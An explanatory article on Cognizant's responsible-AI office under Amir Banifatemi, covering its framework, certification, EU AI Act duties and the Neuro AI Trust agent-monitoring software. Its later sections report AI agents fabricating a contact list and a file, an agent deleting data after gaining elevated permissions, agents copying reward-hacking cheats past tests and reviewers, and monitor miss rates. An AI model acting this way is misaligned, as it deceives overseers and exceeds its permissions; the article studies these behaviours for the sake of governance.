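# Amir Banifatemi on responsible AI in companies: his work and views at Cognizant

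## Banifatemi's role and Cognizant's responsible AI framework

Amir Banifatemi is the Chief Responsible AI Officer of Cognizant, an IT services company with about 350,000 employees that builds and runs AI systems for other firms. In this post he is best known for the view that a company must govern its AI continuously, because a system can change after launch. Enterprise AI World's *Cognizant Neuro AI Trust Helps Enterprises Trust and Scale AI with Confidence* quotes him as saying that AI systems now "interact in ways no single policy check can anticipate". Responsible AI means the policies, roles and technical checks an organisation uses to keep its AI safe, fair, lawful and accountable. For example, a bank that scores loan applications with an AI model might set rules on which data the model may use, name a manager who answers for its decisions, and regularly test whether it rejects comparable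 applicants at different rates.

Cognizant created the position in 2024 to confirm that the AI it develops and deploys is ethical, transparent, safe and accountable, according to its *Sustainability and Corporate Citizenship Report 2024*. The report does not give the month, but Banifatemi was speaking for the company under the title by mid-December. Cognizant does not appear to have made public whom he reports to. It states in his official biography that he is in charge of developing and governing its responsible AI initiatives, but it names no superior. It does publish that its Chief Ethics and Compliance Officer reports to the Chief Legal Officer. Banifatemi's reporting line matters because an officer who answers to the chief executive or the board can usually carry an objection further than one who answers to the head of a business unit.

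In May 2025 Cognizant advertised two senior posts reporting to Banifatemi, its Chief Responsible AI Officer, and the adverts describe in some detail what his office is meant to decide. The first was *Senior Director, Responsible AI Governance and Compliance Lead*. This person would maintain the company's internal AI policies, translate laws and standards into compliance rules, and define "decision rights" (who may approve what) across business units and delivery teams. They would also lead the adoption of AI impact assessments, which weigh a system's societal, legal and ethical risks, and set the route by which high-risk uses go up for review. Under what Cognizant calls a federated approach, the centre sets common standards, and teams working for particular clients or industries keep some flexibility in applying them.

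The second post was Head of Responsible AI Framework. Cognizant wanted someone to design the method that connects its principles to daily engineering work, and to build a team that would spread it "across the enterprise and client environments". The adverts describe what Cognizant hoped its recruits would do, so the office may work differently in practice. They also leave open whether Banifatemi can stop a project that a business unit and a client both want, which is probably the most important point about the office's authority.

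Before joining Cognizant, Banifatemi was chief innovation officer at XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions on technical and social problems, and led its AI competition. He co-founded AI Commons and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Amir Banifatemi*, helped found the AI for Good Global Summit, a yearly Geneva meeting held with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Cognizant goes further and credits him with initiating the AI for Good movement. His earlier employers include the European Space Agency, Airbus and the European Commission. He sits on two expert groups of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), AI Futures and Trustworthy AI Investment, according to OECD's *Amir Banifatemi*.

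### Governing its own AI and selling governance

Cognizant has to govern the AI it uses itself, including agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as calling software tools or moving data, rather than only producing text. The business example in Cognizant's unsigned post *How to Govern Agentic Systems in Real Time* (2026) is a banking assistant that looks up accounts, requests transfers and handles international wires. An agent that misreads an account number may send money to a stranger, while a chatbot that makes the same mistake gives the customer a wrong answer.

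Cognizant's main published example from inside the company is its intranet, 1Cognizant, where it has run a multi-agent system since mid-2025. In such a system, several AI agents exchange messages and hand tasks to one another. Babak Hodjat, the company's Chief AI Officer, cited 11 million inquiries and a 45% reduction in incident tickets in a TahawulTech interview, *Multi-Agent AI lay foundation for AGI-ready enterprises, says Cognizant CAIO*. These figures suggest that the system reduces the support staff's work, but they don't include a rate of wrong answers or improper actions, which someone in Banifatemi's job would need to know.

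Cognizant also sells AI governance services. In December 2026, its *Responsible AI* page offered clients help with strategy, readiness assessments, installing controls, testing, monitoring after launch and preparing for audits. The company also sells Neuro AI Trust, software for monitoring AI systems and enforcing policies on them, which it announced on July 1, 2026. IT Brief UK described the launch as part of a broader effort by Cognizant to become a supplier of AI platforms as well as a systems integrator (a firm that fits other companies' software together). Cognizant therefore has a commercial interest in Banifatemi's central argument that AI needs constant supervision, because it can sell more supervision as more companies accept that argument.

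Banifatemi's office handles both the internal and the commercial work. Cognizant expected its head of framework to coordinate with a product lead, so that the company's software would support the method, and to promote the method to staff and clients. One practical reason to combine the two is that a supplier that must use its own controls should find the awkward ones early. The drawback is that the people who judge whether the method works also help promote it.

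### The Cognizant Trust framework

Cognizant uses its Trust framework to apply its responsible AI standards from a system's design to its retirement. The company introduced the framework after Banifatemi took his post. In April 2025, Cognizant's *Responsible AI* page listed four principles and no framework, and in May the company was still looking for someone to design the overall architecture of one. By October 2025, the page had seven principles and a "TRUST™ Framework" to put them into effect. Cognizant thus seems to have made the framework public between late spring and autumn of 2025, well after the company received its international certificate for AI management.

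"TRUST" is best read as a plain name rather than an acronym, despite the capital letters. Cognizant does not appear to have said anywhere what the letters would stand for, and it now mostly writes "Cognizant Trust".

Cognizant also uses the name for both a method and a software system, which is a more troublesome ambiguity. In June 2026 Cognizant (2026) called the framework a "proprietary methodology", but Hodjat, in the interview with TahawulTech, described the TRUST framework as "itself a multi-agent system" that provides testing, documentation and real-time auditability. Software can block an agent's action within a fraction of a second, while a method takes effect only if staff carry it out, so a client told that "Trust" covers a project would do well to ask which is meant. Below, "the Trust framework" means the method.

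Cognizant has not published a numbered list of its stages, but its public descriptions, the two job adverts and the catalogue of client services allow an uneven reconstruction.

Cognizant's framework starts with a set of standards, which in October 2025 consisted of seven principles: AI should be safe and reliable, transparent and explainable, human-empowered, secure and privacy-enhanced, fair and inclusive, accountable and auditable, and scalable and sustainable. Few companies would object to any of these. Cognizant enforces them through what it calls "stage-appropriate controls", which are checks suited to each stage of a system's life. The company has not published these controls and may never do so, as the method is proprietary.

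The next step is risk assessment, which includes the impact assessments described in the governance advert. Cognizant wants its governance to be "risk-tiered", so that systems able to do more harm get a closer look. Under such a scheme, a tool that summarises meeting notes would pass quickly, while one that ranks job candidates would be sent for further review. Cognizant has not published where it draws the lines between tiers.

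Cognizant is a little more specific about testing. It offers to test AI systems for bias, performance and traceability, which means that someone can later reconstruct how a system reached a result. It doesn't state what counts as passing, so a client would have to settle in the contract how large a difference between groups of customers counts as bias, or how many errors are too many.

Monitoring begins after launch, and Banifatemi emphasizes this stage most in his own argument. Cognizant combines it with incident response. The company promises "playbooks", or prepared instructions for staff to follow when a system fails, and "recourse pathways", which presumably let a person harmed by an AI decision contest it. Cognizant doesn't say how quickly staff must react or who has to tell the client or the public.

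Cognizant's framework is least detailed on retiring AI systems. The company's principles have covered decommissioning since at least the 2024 report, and it now sells "responsible system decommissioning" as part of its testing service, but it does not explain what makes decommissioning responsible. This matters for AI agents because someone has to withdraw the agent's access to other systems, keep its records for later disputes and find out which other agents still depend on it.

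Much of this detail comes from what Cognizant offers to clients. The company describes one framework for both its clients' systems and its own, so it is reasonable to suppose that it treats them similarly, but a list of services is weak evidence of internal practice. A count of the systems that Cognizant has assessed, sent back for changes or withdrawn under the framework would be stronger evidence, but the company does not appear to have released one.

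### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and the NIST framework

The best outside evidence about Cognizant's internal practice is its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. To be certified, an insurer that uses AI to sort claims, for example, would have to satisfy an independent auditor that it has a policy on AI, that somebody is responsible for the claims system, that staff assess the system's risks and its effects on policyholders, and that managers review the results and correct what goes wrong.

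On December 16, 2024, Cognizant (2024) announced that it was the first global IT services company to receive accredited certification under this standard. The certifier was DNV, which audits management systems. "Accredited" means that RvA, the Dutch accreditation council, has checked DNV's competence as a certifier. DNV confirms that Cognizant was its first customer to receive accredited certification under the standard.

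The certification's scope is less clear. The 2024 announcement refers to Cognizant's "artificial intelligence management system" and lists no sites. In June 2026 Cognizant reported that it had extended the certification "beyond its global headquarters to seven other locations", which implies that the original certificate covered only the headquarters in Teaneck, New Jersey. The 2024 announcement could suggest broader coverage, because it described consistent AI governance "across all client engagements and internal operations". The company now claims certification for "key delivery centers and service lines" but doesn't name them. A client relying on the certificate should therefore ask whether it covers the team and site that will do the work.

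The certificate is very probably still valid. Cognizant gives end dates in 2027 for two of its other ISO certificates, on information security and business continuity, but none for this one. Management system certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks, so the original would run until December 2027. The recent extension to new sites and Cognizant's continued use of the certificate in December 2026 also suggest that it is still valid.

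An ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines an organisation's management system, checking whether it has the required processes and follows them. Barbara Frencia, who heads DNV's certification business, accurately said that Cognizant had "put process governance in place". The audit does not measure how often a model is wrong or whether an agent can be tricked into making a payment. A certified company can assess a risk, record it, accept it and release a product that then fails. Good process presumably makes this less likely, but the certificate does not show by how much.

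Cognizant has at times claimed more for the certificate than this. Banifatemi said in the announcement that it "reinforces our leadership in building safe AI systems", and Cognizant later wrote that adherence to such a standard can help assure clients that they can trust the company to build AI systems and agents. The certificate gives a client some reason to trust Cognizant's procedures at the certified sites, but judging whether a particular agent is safe requires testing that agent.

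Cognizant also relies on the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A retailer whose AI assistant handles refunds could use it by making one manager responsible for the assistant (govern), working out which customers lose out if it makes mistakes (map), counting how often it refuses a valid claim (measure), and passing doubtful claims to staff until that number falls (manage). Nobody issues official certificates for the framework, so Cognizant's statement that its standards "align with" the framework's characteristics of trustworthy AI is the company's own assessment.

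The same is true of the alignment it claims with the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. In October 2025 Cognizant said it used UNESCO's ethical assessment to look for risks before AI systems reach the public. By December 2026 it wrote only that it "is assessing its adherence" to the operational standards in that assessment. Cognizant does not explain why the later claim is more modest.

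## Why he wants continuous checks, and what he asks of regulators

Banifatemi set out his case for continuous supervision in two texts from January 2026. He wrote *Agile AI governance* for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos with Karla Yee Amezaga, who leads the Forum's work on AI and data governance. That text addresses governments as well as companies. He alone signed the other, Cognizant's *A blueprint for real-time AI assurance*, which is closer to a sales document.

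The argument is much the same in both. AI systems change after launch, and the most serious operational risks appear only then. A yearly audit will probably miss them because the auditor sees the system at only one moment. Companies should therefore adopt continuous assurance, which means monitoring and testing an AI system throughout its use and keeping records that show its controls are working.

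Suppose a bank's credit-scoring model passes its audit in January. The bank grants 1,000 loans a month, and 2% of borrowers miss a payment within three months. In April it starts finding customers through a price-comparison website. Many of them have irregular incomes, which were rare in the model's training data. The model misjudges these applicants, and the share of new borrowers who miss an early payment rises to 5%. Engineers call this kind of change in a system's behaviour or accuracy after launch "drift". By the next January the bank has granted 9,000 loans since the change, and 450 of those borrowers will miss an early payment, 270 more than the bank expected.

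How much monthly monitoring would reduce the damage depends on what the bank measures. If it tracks missed payments, it must wait until the end of July for three full months of data on the April loans. By then it has granted 4,000 loans, with 120 extra missed payments. If it also tracks who is applying, it could notice the jump in irregular incomes at the end of April, after 1,000 loans and 30 extra missed payments. Both scenarios assume that somebody reads the alert and fixes the problem at once.

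### The three shifts

Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga want companies to move from point-in-time audits, which review a system at one moment, to constant monitoring. The tools they list include automated red-teaming, in which software attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, and anomaly detection, which flags unusual behaviour. They cite AI Verify, a Singaporean toolkit that tests systems in use for robustness, factual accuracy, bias and toxic language, as a national example. They take it to show that continuous assessment is feasible for a whole country, but it is better evidence that standard tests are feasible, because the toolkit works in evaluation cycles. If a bank ran one every quarter, a model could still drift for almost three months before anyone noticed.

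Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga also want guardrails, the rules or filters that limit what an AI system may say or do, to adapt to circumstances. For example, a bank's AI agent might normally be allowed to send payments of up to €1,000, but lose that permission as soon as it tries to pay several accounts it has never dealt with. Letting a guardrail loosen by itself is riskier than letting it tighten, because an attacker could behave well for a month to gain wider permissions. They don't discuss who would have to approve such a change.

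The third shift is from separate oversight by each company and country to shared assurance. They cite the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on conduct for developers of advanced AI, as well as a Singaporean assurance pilot and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They reason that no company or government can evaluate AI risks alone, and that common definitions and test methods would let them learn from each other's failures. This seems right, but the Hiroshima process and the safety institutes deal mainly with advanced models and their makers. The bank's trouble came from how one model handled one group of new customers, and it is less clear which shared body would have found that problem.

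### How well the premises hold

AI systems change after launch, although many companies train the model inside once and leave it fixed until someone installs a new version. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga write that generative and agentic systems "adapt through reinforcement", which suggests that such systems generally learn as they work. In the Cognizant post, Banifatemi lists more causes of change, including updates, retraining, changing data and interaction between AI components. The European Commission's *Recital 155* page gives learning after sale as one reason for monitoring AI systems, alongside the need to learn from experience and correct faults in time.

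The model changes when the bank retrains it or a supplier delivers a new version. The data change when different people apply, as in the example. A tool changes if, say, a credit bureau starts reporting income before tax instead of after tax. Users' habits change too, and loan officers may start treating an advisory score as the final decision.

A bank can test a new version of a model before switching to it, so a point-in-time audit works well then. But the bank doesn't decide when its applicants change, so there is no obvious moment to test for that. Banifatemi's case for continuous checks is therefore strongest for changes in data, outside tools and users, and for online models that a supplier updates without notice. It is weaker for changes to a model that the company controls.

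The premise that the most serious risks appear later has less support. Banifatemi bases it on his experience in international policy forums and gives no figures on when failures occurred. Some of the worst failures can happen on the first day. An agent could publish a hospital's patient records with its first action, and an alert one second later couldn't undo the damage. If a credit model is biased from the start, monitoring will reveal the bias only after the bank has refused people, but a test on past applications could reveal it before launch.

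EU lawmakers took seriously the danger of an AI system's first action when they banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as those that foreseeably and reproducibly produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. A provider must have the safeguards in place when it puts the system on the market and must correct misuse that comes to light later.

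Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga ask companies to build automated assessments into development and to monitor "across the full AI lifecycle". Banifatemi doesn't propose abolishing tests before launch, but a company on a tight budget could mistakenly read "from point-in-time audits to continuous monitoring" as permission to cut them.

### Trust as a business advantage

Banifatemi also makes a commercial case for continuous governance, writing in the Cognizant post that it can turn compliance into a competitive advantage. He and Yee Amezaga advise companies to treat trust as "a strategic capability, not a checkbox". In the Davos article, they write that evidence across sectors shows that organisations with systematic monitoring and transparent reporting have fewer deployment delays, smoother dealings with supervisors and faster growth in high-risk uses. They name no study for this in the text and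 give no figures.

The claim is plausible, because a bank with up-to-date records can answer a supervisor's question in a day instead of spending perhaps a month reconstructing what its model did. But well-run companies probably monitor more and also launch faster, so a simple comparison would overstate how much monitoring helps. A convincing study would compare similar projects with and without monitoring, and count the staff time lost to false alarms. Without such a study, the claim is a weak reason to buy monitoring, particularly when the company making it sells monitoring.

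### What the EU AI Act requires

In the Cognizant post, Banifatemi writes that the EU AI Act, new US state laws and guidance from sector supervisors share one expectation: "AI systems must be governed continuously, not audited occasionally." The AI Act is the easiest part of this claim to check, because he names no particular state law or piece of guidance. The Act places greater duties on riskier uses of AI, and it classes uses such as credit scoring and sorting job applications as high-risk.

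The Act supports him in part, but it also includes a substantial check at a single moment. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider (the company that supplies it) must reduce the system's risks, use suitable data, log the system's activity, document how it works and provide for human oversight. Human oversight means that a person can understand, approve, stop or reverse what the system does. A conformity assessment then checks whether the system meets these requirements. For credit scoring, the provider carries out this assessment without an outside body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, which still shows the wording from before the 2026 amendments.

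The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. New kinds of applicant presumably don't count either, since they don't change the system itself.

After selling a high-risk AI system, providers must gather and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime so that they can evaluate its "continuous compliance", according to the current wording on the European Commission's *Article 72* page. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems, which is one of Banifatemi's main concerns. Deployers, the companies that use the system, must also ensure human oversight and monitoring, according to the Commission's overview of the Act.

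Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, they have at most 15 days after learning of an incident, ten if somebody has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

Banifatemi's summary nevertheless goes further than the law. Article 72 sets no frequency for monitoring and requires only that it be proportionate to the risk, so a monthly review of a slow-changing credit model might well be enough. The duty also covers only high-risk systems. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission estimates that 85% of AI systems face no requirements, a figure from when it was preparing the law.

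The high-risk duties also have no practical effect yet. When Banifatemi published his post on January 20, 2026, the duties for uses such as credit scoring were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed a delay. Parliament and the Council then postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The main dates below come from the Commission's overview and its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

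| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material |
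| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and border control |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys |

The omnibus postpones the sections that define high-risk systems and set most of the duties for them, but it doesn't postpone Articles 72 and 73, so monitoring and incident reporting duties have formally applied since August 2026. In *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation on the proposed delay, European Commission officials explained that such duties would have no effect until the definition applies, because no system counts as high-risk before then. Lawmakers postponed the same sections in the final text, so the explanation should still hold. In December 2026 the AI Act therefore does not oblige a bank to monitor its credit model, though financial law may.

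The Act has another gap that bears on Banifatemi's argument. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk duties start, they will cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A credit model launched in November 2027 and never redesigned could drift, losing accuracy for years as the applicants change, and the Act would apparently never require anyone to monitor it. The rule is stricter for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by August 2, 2030.

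### What he asks of policymakers

Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga ask policymakers for national AI observatories, international cooperation, standard incident reports with legal protection for early disclosure, and rules that adapt. They give each request only a line or two and leave most of the details open.

The observatories would collect test results and incident data from many sectors. A bank with 270 extra missed payments may blame its marketing. An observatory that saw the same increase at ten banks could find that they all used one supplier's model. It would need data that companies prefer to keep from competitors, and Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga don't say whether companies would have to hand it over.

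They want cooperation between countries because international businesses otherwise face "a compliance maze" and governments miss risks that cross borders. The European Commission has taken a step toward this by seeking to align its incident reports with an OECD reporting framework. But cooperation is slow even inside the EU. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only some member states, including Ireland and Italy, that had told the Commission which authority was their contact point for the Act.

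#### Safe harbour for early disclosure

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions, in this case reporting a problem early. Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga hope it would encourage companies to disclose failures and learn from them together. They don't specify whether it would cover fines, lawsuits by victims or both.

The best argument for it is that the company running an AI system is usually the first to know about a failure, and sometimes the only one. If a report may lead to a fine, the company's lawyers have a reason to call the failure minor or to wait until they are certain. Meanwhile, other companies keep using the same model. The problem is worst for near misses. If an agent tries to send a large payment to a stranger and fails only because the account is closed, no customer will complain, and regulators will hear of it only if the company chooses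 to tell them.

However, a safe harbour may reward companies for doing what the law already requires, since Article 73 makes reports of serious incidents compulsory. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the aims of these reports. Protecting companies from penalties would bring more early warnings but weaken accountability. For example, a bank might skip pre-launch tests to save money and then wrongly refuse applicants because its model discriminated. By reporting the problem promptly, it could escape the fine and keep the savings.

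A narrow safe harbour could answer much of this objection. It would protect reports of near misses and early drift, which the Act doesn't require, and keep penalties for serious harm, recklessness and concealment. Article 73 of the EU AI Act contains no safe harbour, though it allows a provider to send an incomplete first report and finish it later. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it doesn't rule out a fine.

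#### Rules that adjust themselves

Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga also want rules that vary with risk and adapt to evidence. They point to the idea of regulations that change when observed effects cross a preset threshold, much as health authorities respond to the spread of a disease. For example, lenders might have to test for bias monthly instead of yearly once complaints about credit models passed a certain number.

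Such rules could respond faster than legislators can. The omnibus took about nine months from proposal to law, which the Future of Privacy Forum considers swift. The AI Act already allows a milder form of adaptation, since the Commission must review the list of high-risk uses every year and can amend it without the full legislative procedure. In its first review, in May 2026, the Commission did not change the list but identified a possible gap concerning AI-generated sexual images, which the omnibus addresses with its new ban.

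The main objection is that companies can't easily prepare for a rule that may move. The EU faced this problem with the high-risk duties. The Commission first proposed that they start after it confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. It argued that the original timetable did not match the time needed to prepare. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that the Commission could bring the start forward and leave suppliers of systems such as credit models six months to comply. Parliament and the Council chose a fixed timetable instead, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* (2026) reports.

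That decision counts against movable start dates more than against adaptive rules in general. Even fixed dates gave companies less certainty than they appeared to, since lawmakers postponed the original ones only days before they were due to take effect. A more troubling weakness is that thresholds depend on honest reporting. If rules tighten once companies have reported a certain number of incidents, every company has a reason to report fewer. Adaptive rules would therefore need either a safe harbour that companies trust or inspectors who can find unreported failures.

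## How Cognizant's software monitors and restrains AI agents

AI agents are harder to govern than chatbots because they take actions, often faster than anyone can step in. *Your company's AI could delete everything in 9 seconds* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a real company where an agent gained elevated permissions and deleted data in nine seconds, which only a check before the deletion could have prevented.

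Agents also pass tasks to each other, so harm can build up through steps that each look acceptable. In mid-2025 four agents were organising an event in AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent to look it up. That agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them that there was no list. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recount the episode in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared for the country's industry department. Creating an empty file looks harmless, so a filter that judged each step separately would have had little reason to stop it.

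Cognizant describes the problem similarly in its unsigned guide of August 10, 2026, arguing that controls designed to judge a single question and answer cannot detect a risk that builds across a chain of tool calls or a conversation among agents. The company offers Neuro AI Trust as a solution.

### From a proposed action to a record

Suppose a customer asks a bank's AI assistant to send $3,000 abroad. One agent looks up the account, another prepares the transfer and a third proposes to send the wire. As Cognizant describes it, Neuro AI Trust checks each step, including the messages between the agents, before it takes effect.

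Guardian agents are AI agents that monitor other AI systems. According to Cognizant (2026), they follow agents across several steps and look for patterns that a check on a single message would miss, such as disputes that repeat without resolution or agents that keep escalating a case to one another. The term isn't Cognizant's own. Deloitte reports that the research firm Gartner divides guardian agents into monitors, which track actions; reviewers, which check output; and protectors, which can block actions or change permissions. Cognizant's guardian agents seem to be mostly monitors.

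A policy engine then compares the proposed wire with the bank's rules, which might forbid payments to certain countries and require a person's approval above $10,000. The engine can permit the wire, issue a warning or block it. If the case is risky or ambiguous, it can also pause the wire and send it to a human reviewer. Cognizant doesn't explain whether an action that draws a warning still goes ahead. A bank should find out, because if it does, the wire will go through even when nobody reads the warning.

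The bank's compliance staff can change the rules without editing code, and Cognizant promises that a new rule reaches every connected agent at once. This would be useful when a government adds a foreign bank to its sanctions list. But a typing error that turned a limit of $10,000 into $100,000 would spread just as fast, so a bank would be wise to have a second person approve each change.

Cognizant divides the software into two layers. The control layer contains the guardian agents and reports on the health, performance, security and risk of the bank's AI systems. The intelligence layer evaluates interactions and enforces the rules, so it does most of the controlling despite the layers' names. A dashboard brings the two together.

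### Records and agent identity

Finally, Neuro AI Trust stores a record of the wire. Cognizant wants the record to show which agent acted, which agent gave it the task, which tool it used, which version of the policy applied and whether the agent had the authority to act. It should also include the outcome and anything a human reviewer did. The policy version matters because the rules may have changed between the wire and the complaint about it.

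Authority is harder to record properly. For example, an agent that is only allowed to read accounts could send the payment agent a request to transfer money, and the payment agent could carry it out because it has permission to make payments. A log of only the last step would show an authorised payment. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and giving an agent that receives a task only the permissions it needs for that task. They also recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity, tied to a named person who is responsible for it. Without that, a bank running 50 copies of its payment agent might know only that one of them sent the money.

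Good records make it easier to find the step that caused a failure, but some failures have no such step. Reid and colleagues point out that many individually reasonable actions can together cause harm, which an investigator can then attribute only to the agents as a group. Records also cover only what the software monitors. Cognizant offers to reconstruct "captured" interactions, so it cannot reconstruct what an agent did if a department connected it to the payment system but not to Neuro AI Trust.

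### What the ServiceNow integration adds

On June 4, 2026, about four weeks before the launch of Neuro AI Trust, Cognizant (2026) announced that it had integrated the software with the AI Control Tower of ServiceNow, a large supplier of business software. The Control Tower gives a company an inventory of its AI systems and agents, with their identities and permissions, so the company can supervise agents it might otherwise not know it has. Neuro AI Trust adds live monitoring and enforcement. In the bank's case, the Control Tower would list the payment agent and what it may do, while Neuro AI Trust would check whether this wire should go ahead.

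The two products also overlap, since the Control Tower can detect an agent that exceeds its permissions and shut it down in real time, according to APMdigest. Techzine called ServiceNow's plan to offer such a kill switch for AI outside its own platform "ambitious and technically very challenging". One difficulty is that an agent may have started other agents, which can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that a shutdown also stop the agents further down the chain. A client with both products would need to decide which one stops an agent and who resolves a half-finished transfer. Cognizant's announcement mostly describes what the integration is "designed to" do and names no client that uses it.

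Neither product can monitor or restrain agents that belong to someone else. If a customer uses a personal AI agent to talk to the bank's assistant, the bank can check how its own assistant responds, but it can't inspect the customer's agent or change its permissions.

### Two banking cases

Cognizant illustrates the software with two cases from a banking assistant. It presents them as scenarios, and neither appears to describe a real client.

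In one example, a customer asks why the bank declined a $12,000 card charge. Four agents with deliberately conflicting goals review the decision: one looks for fraud, one protects revenue, one represents the customer's experience and one applies the bank's risk policy. They split two to two. Each agent's contribution looks legitimate, and none blocks the charge outright. Neuro AI Trust detects the deadlock, stops the agents from deciding themselves and sends the case to a human reviewer, along with the votes, the evidence and the relevant policy. The reviewer can decide or ask for one more piece of customer verification.

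This seems a sensible use of disagreement, but a wrong decision on which all four agents agree is harder to spot than a tie. If each agent erred in 10% of cases, all four would be wrong together once in 10,000 cases if their errors were unrelated, but once in ten if they always erred in the same cases. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. They also warn that agents tend to drift towards the majority view, and suggest having each agent answer before it sees the others' votes. A bank that relies on the four votes should do that, and probably run the agents on different models too.

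Cognizant's other case is structuring, in which someone splits a large sum into smaller transfers to stay under a limit. The guide gives no amounts, but a customer might, for example, attempt three transfers of $4,000 in a session with a $10,000 limit. A check on single transfers would permit all three. A check on the session's total would stop the third, which would bring the total to $12,000, but $8,000 would already have left the account.

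Adding up three numbers doesn't require AI, and banks have looked for structuring for decades. Cognizant's software could help when three different agents each make one of the transfers, because each agent's log would show only $4,000. The result still depends on which transfers the bank chooses to add up. If the customer makes two transfers today and the third tomorrow, a total that restarts with each session will never exceed $8,000. A weekly total for each customer would catch this, but it would also stop more people who are simply paying a builder in instalments.

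### Whether it works

In Cognizant's announcement of the software's launch in July 2026, Banifatemi said, "We know it is effective because we have applied it" to the company's own AI systems. Cognizant had already deployed it on its intranet. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cognizant launches Neuro AI Trust for enterprise AI*, wrote that this use gives the company "a reference point". It shows that the software runs in a large organisation and that Cognizant is willing to rely on it, but not how much the software catches.

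Four figures would support Banifatemi's statement much better: the share of harmful actions the software stops, the share of harmless actions it stops by mistake, the delay it adds and the number of incidents it has prevented. Suppose an intranet's agents take a million actions a month, 100 of them harmful. Software that detected 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would stop 90 harmful actions, miss ten and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A half-second delay on each of 40 steps would keep a customer waiting an extra 20 seconds.

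Cognizant doesn't appear to have published any of these figures for Neuro AI Trust. Its launch announcement and August guide contain none, and the *Neuro AI Trust* page lists six groups of industries that could use the software but gives no test results. The announcement cites a Gartner finding that organisations with AI governance platforms are 3.4 times more likely to govern AI effectively than those without. That finding is about AI governance platforms in general, and organisations that already govern AI well may be more likely to buy one.

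Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, has published much more about a comparable check. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, attacked the system with synthetic examples, and Anthropic's improvements cut the share of these attacks that auto mode missed from 12% to 7%. Incidents that auto mode prevented inside Anthropic include a mass shutdown that would have destroyed work running on hundreds of processors.

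An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check raised false alarms on 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. A buyer can examine and challenge these numbers, although Anthropic is also a vendor, 52 cases are few, and coding differs from banking. Cognizant could produce similar numbers by planting a few hundred forbidden requests on its intranet and counting how many its software stops.

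### Cheating that spreads among agents

Cognizant warns in its guide that agents may reinforce "one another's flawed reasoning". *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that something like this happens. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and main analysis of each in advance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. Their instructions forbade cheating and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could still cheat, for example by writing code that just returned the answer the faulty test expected.

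When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 4% of agents cheated when they had seen only honest entries, compared with 94% when they had seen a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These results support watching the whole system. Reid and colleagues reach the same conclusion, writing that individually safe agents don't necessarily make a safe system. However, testing the agents together before launch could also reveal such behaviour, so the results support that kind of testing as much as continuous monitoring.

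Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer comes closest to testing a guardian agent. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat, nearly always labeled as rejected, went on to cheat too. If a bank's reviewer checked every action, as Cognizant intends, it would presumably reject nearly all of the copied cheats. But the bank would have to deal with many more attempts, and the reviewer could make a mistake on any of them.

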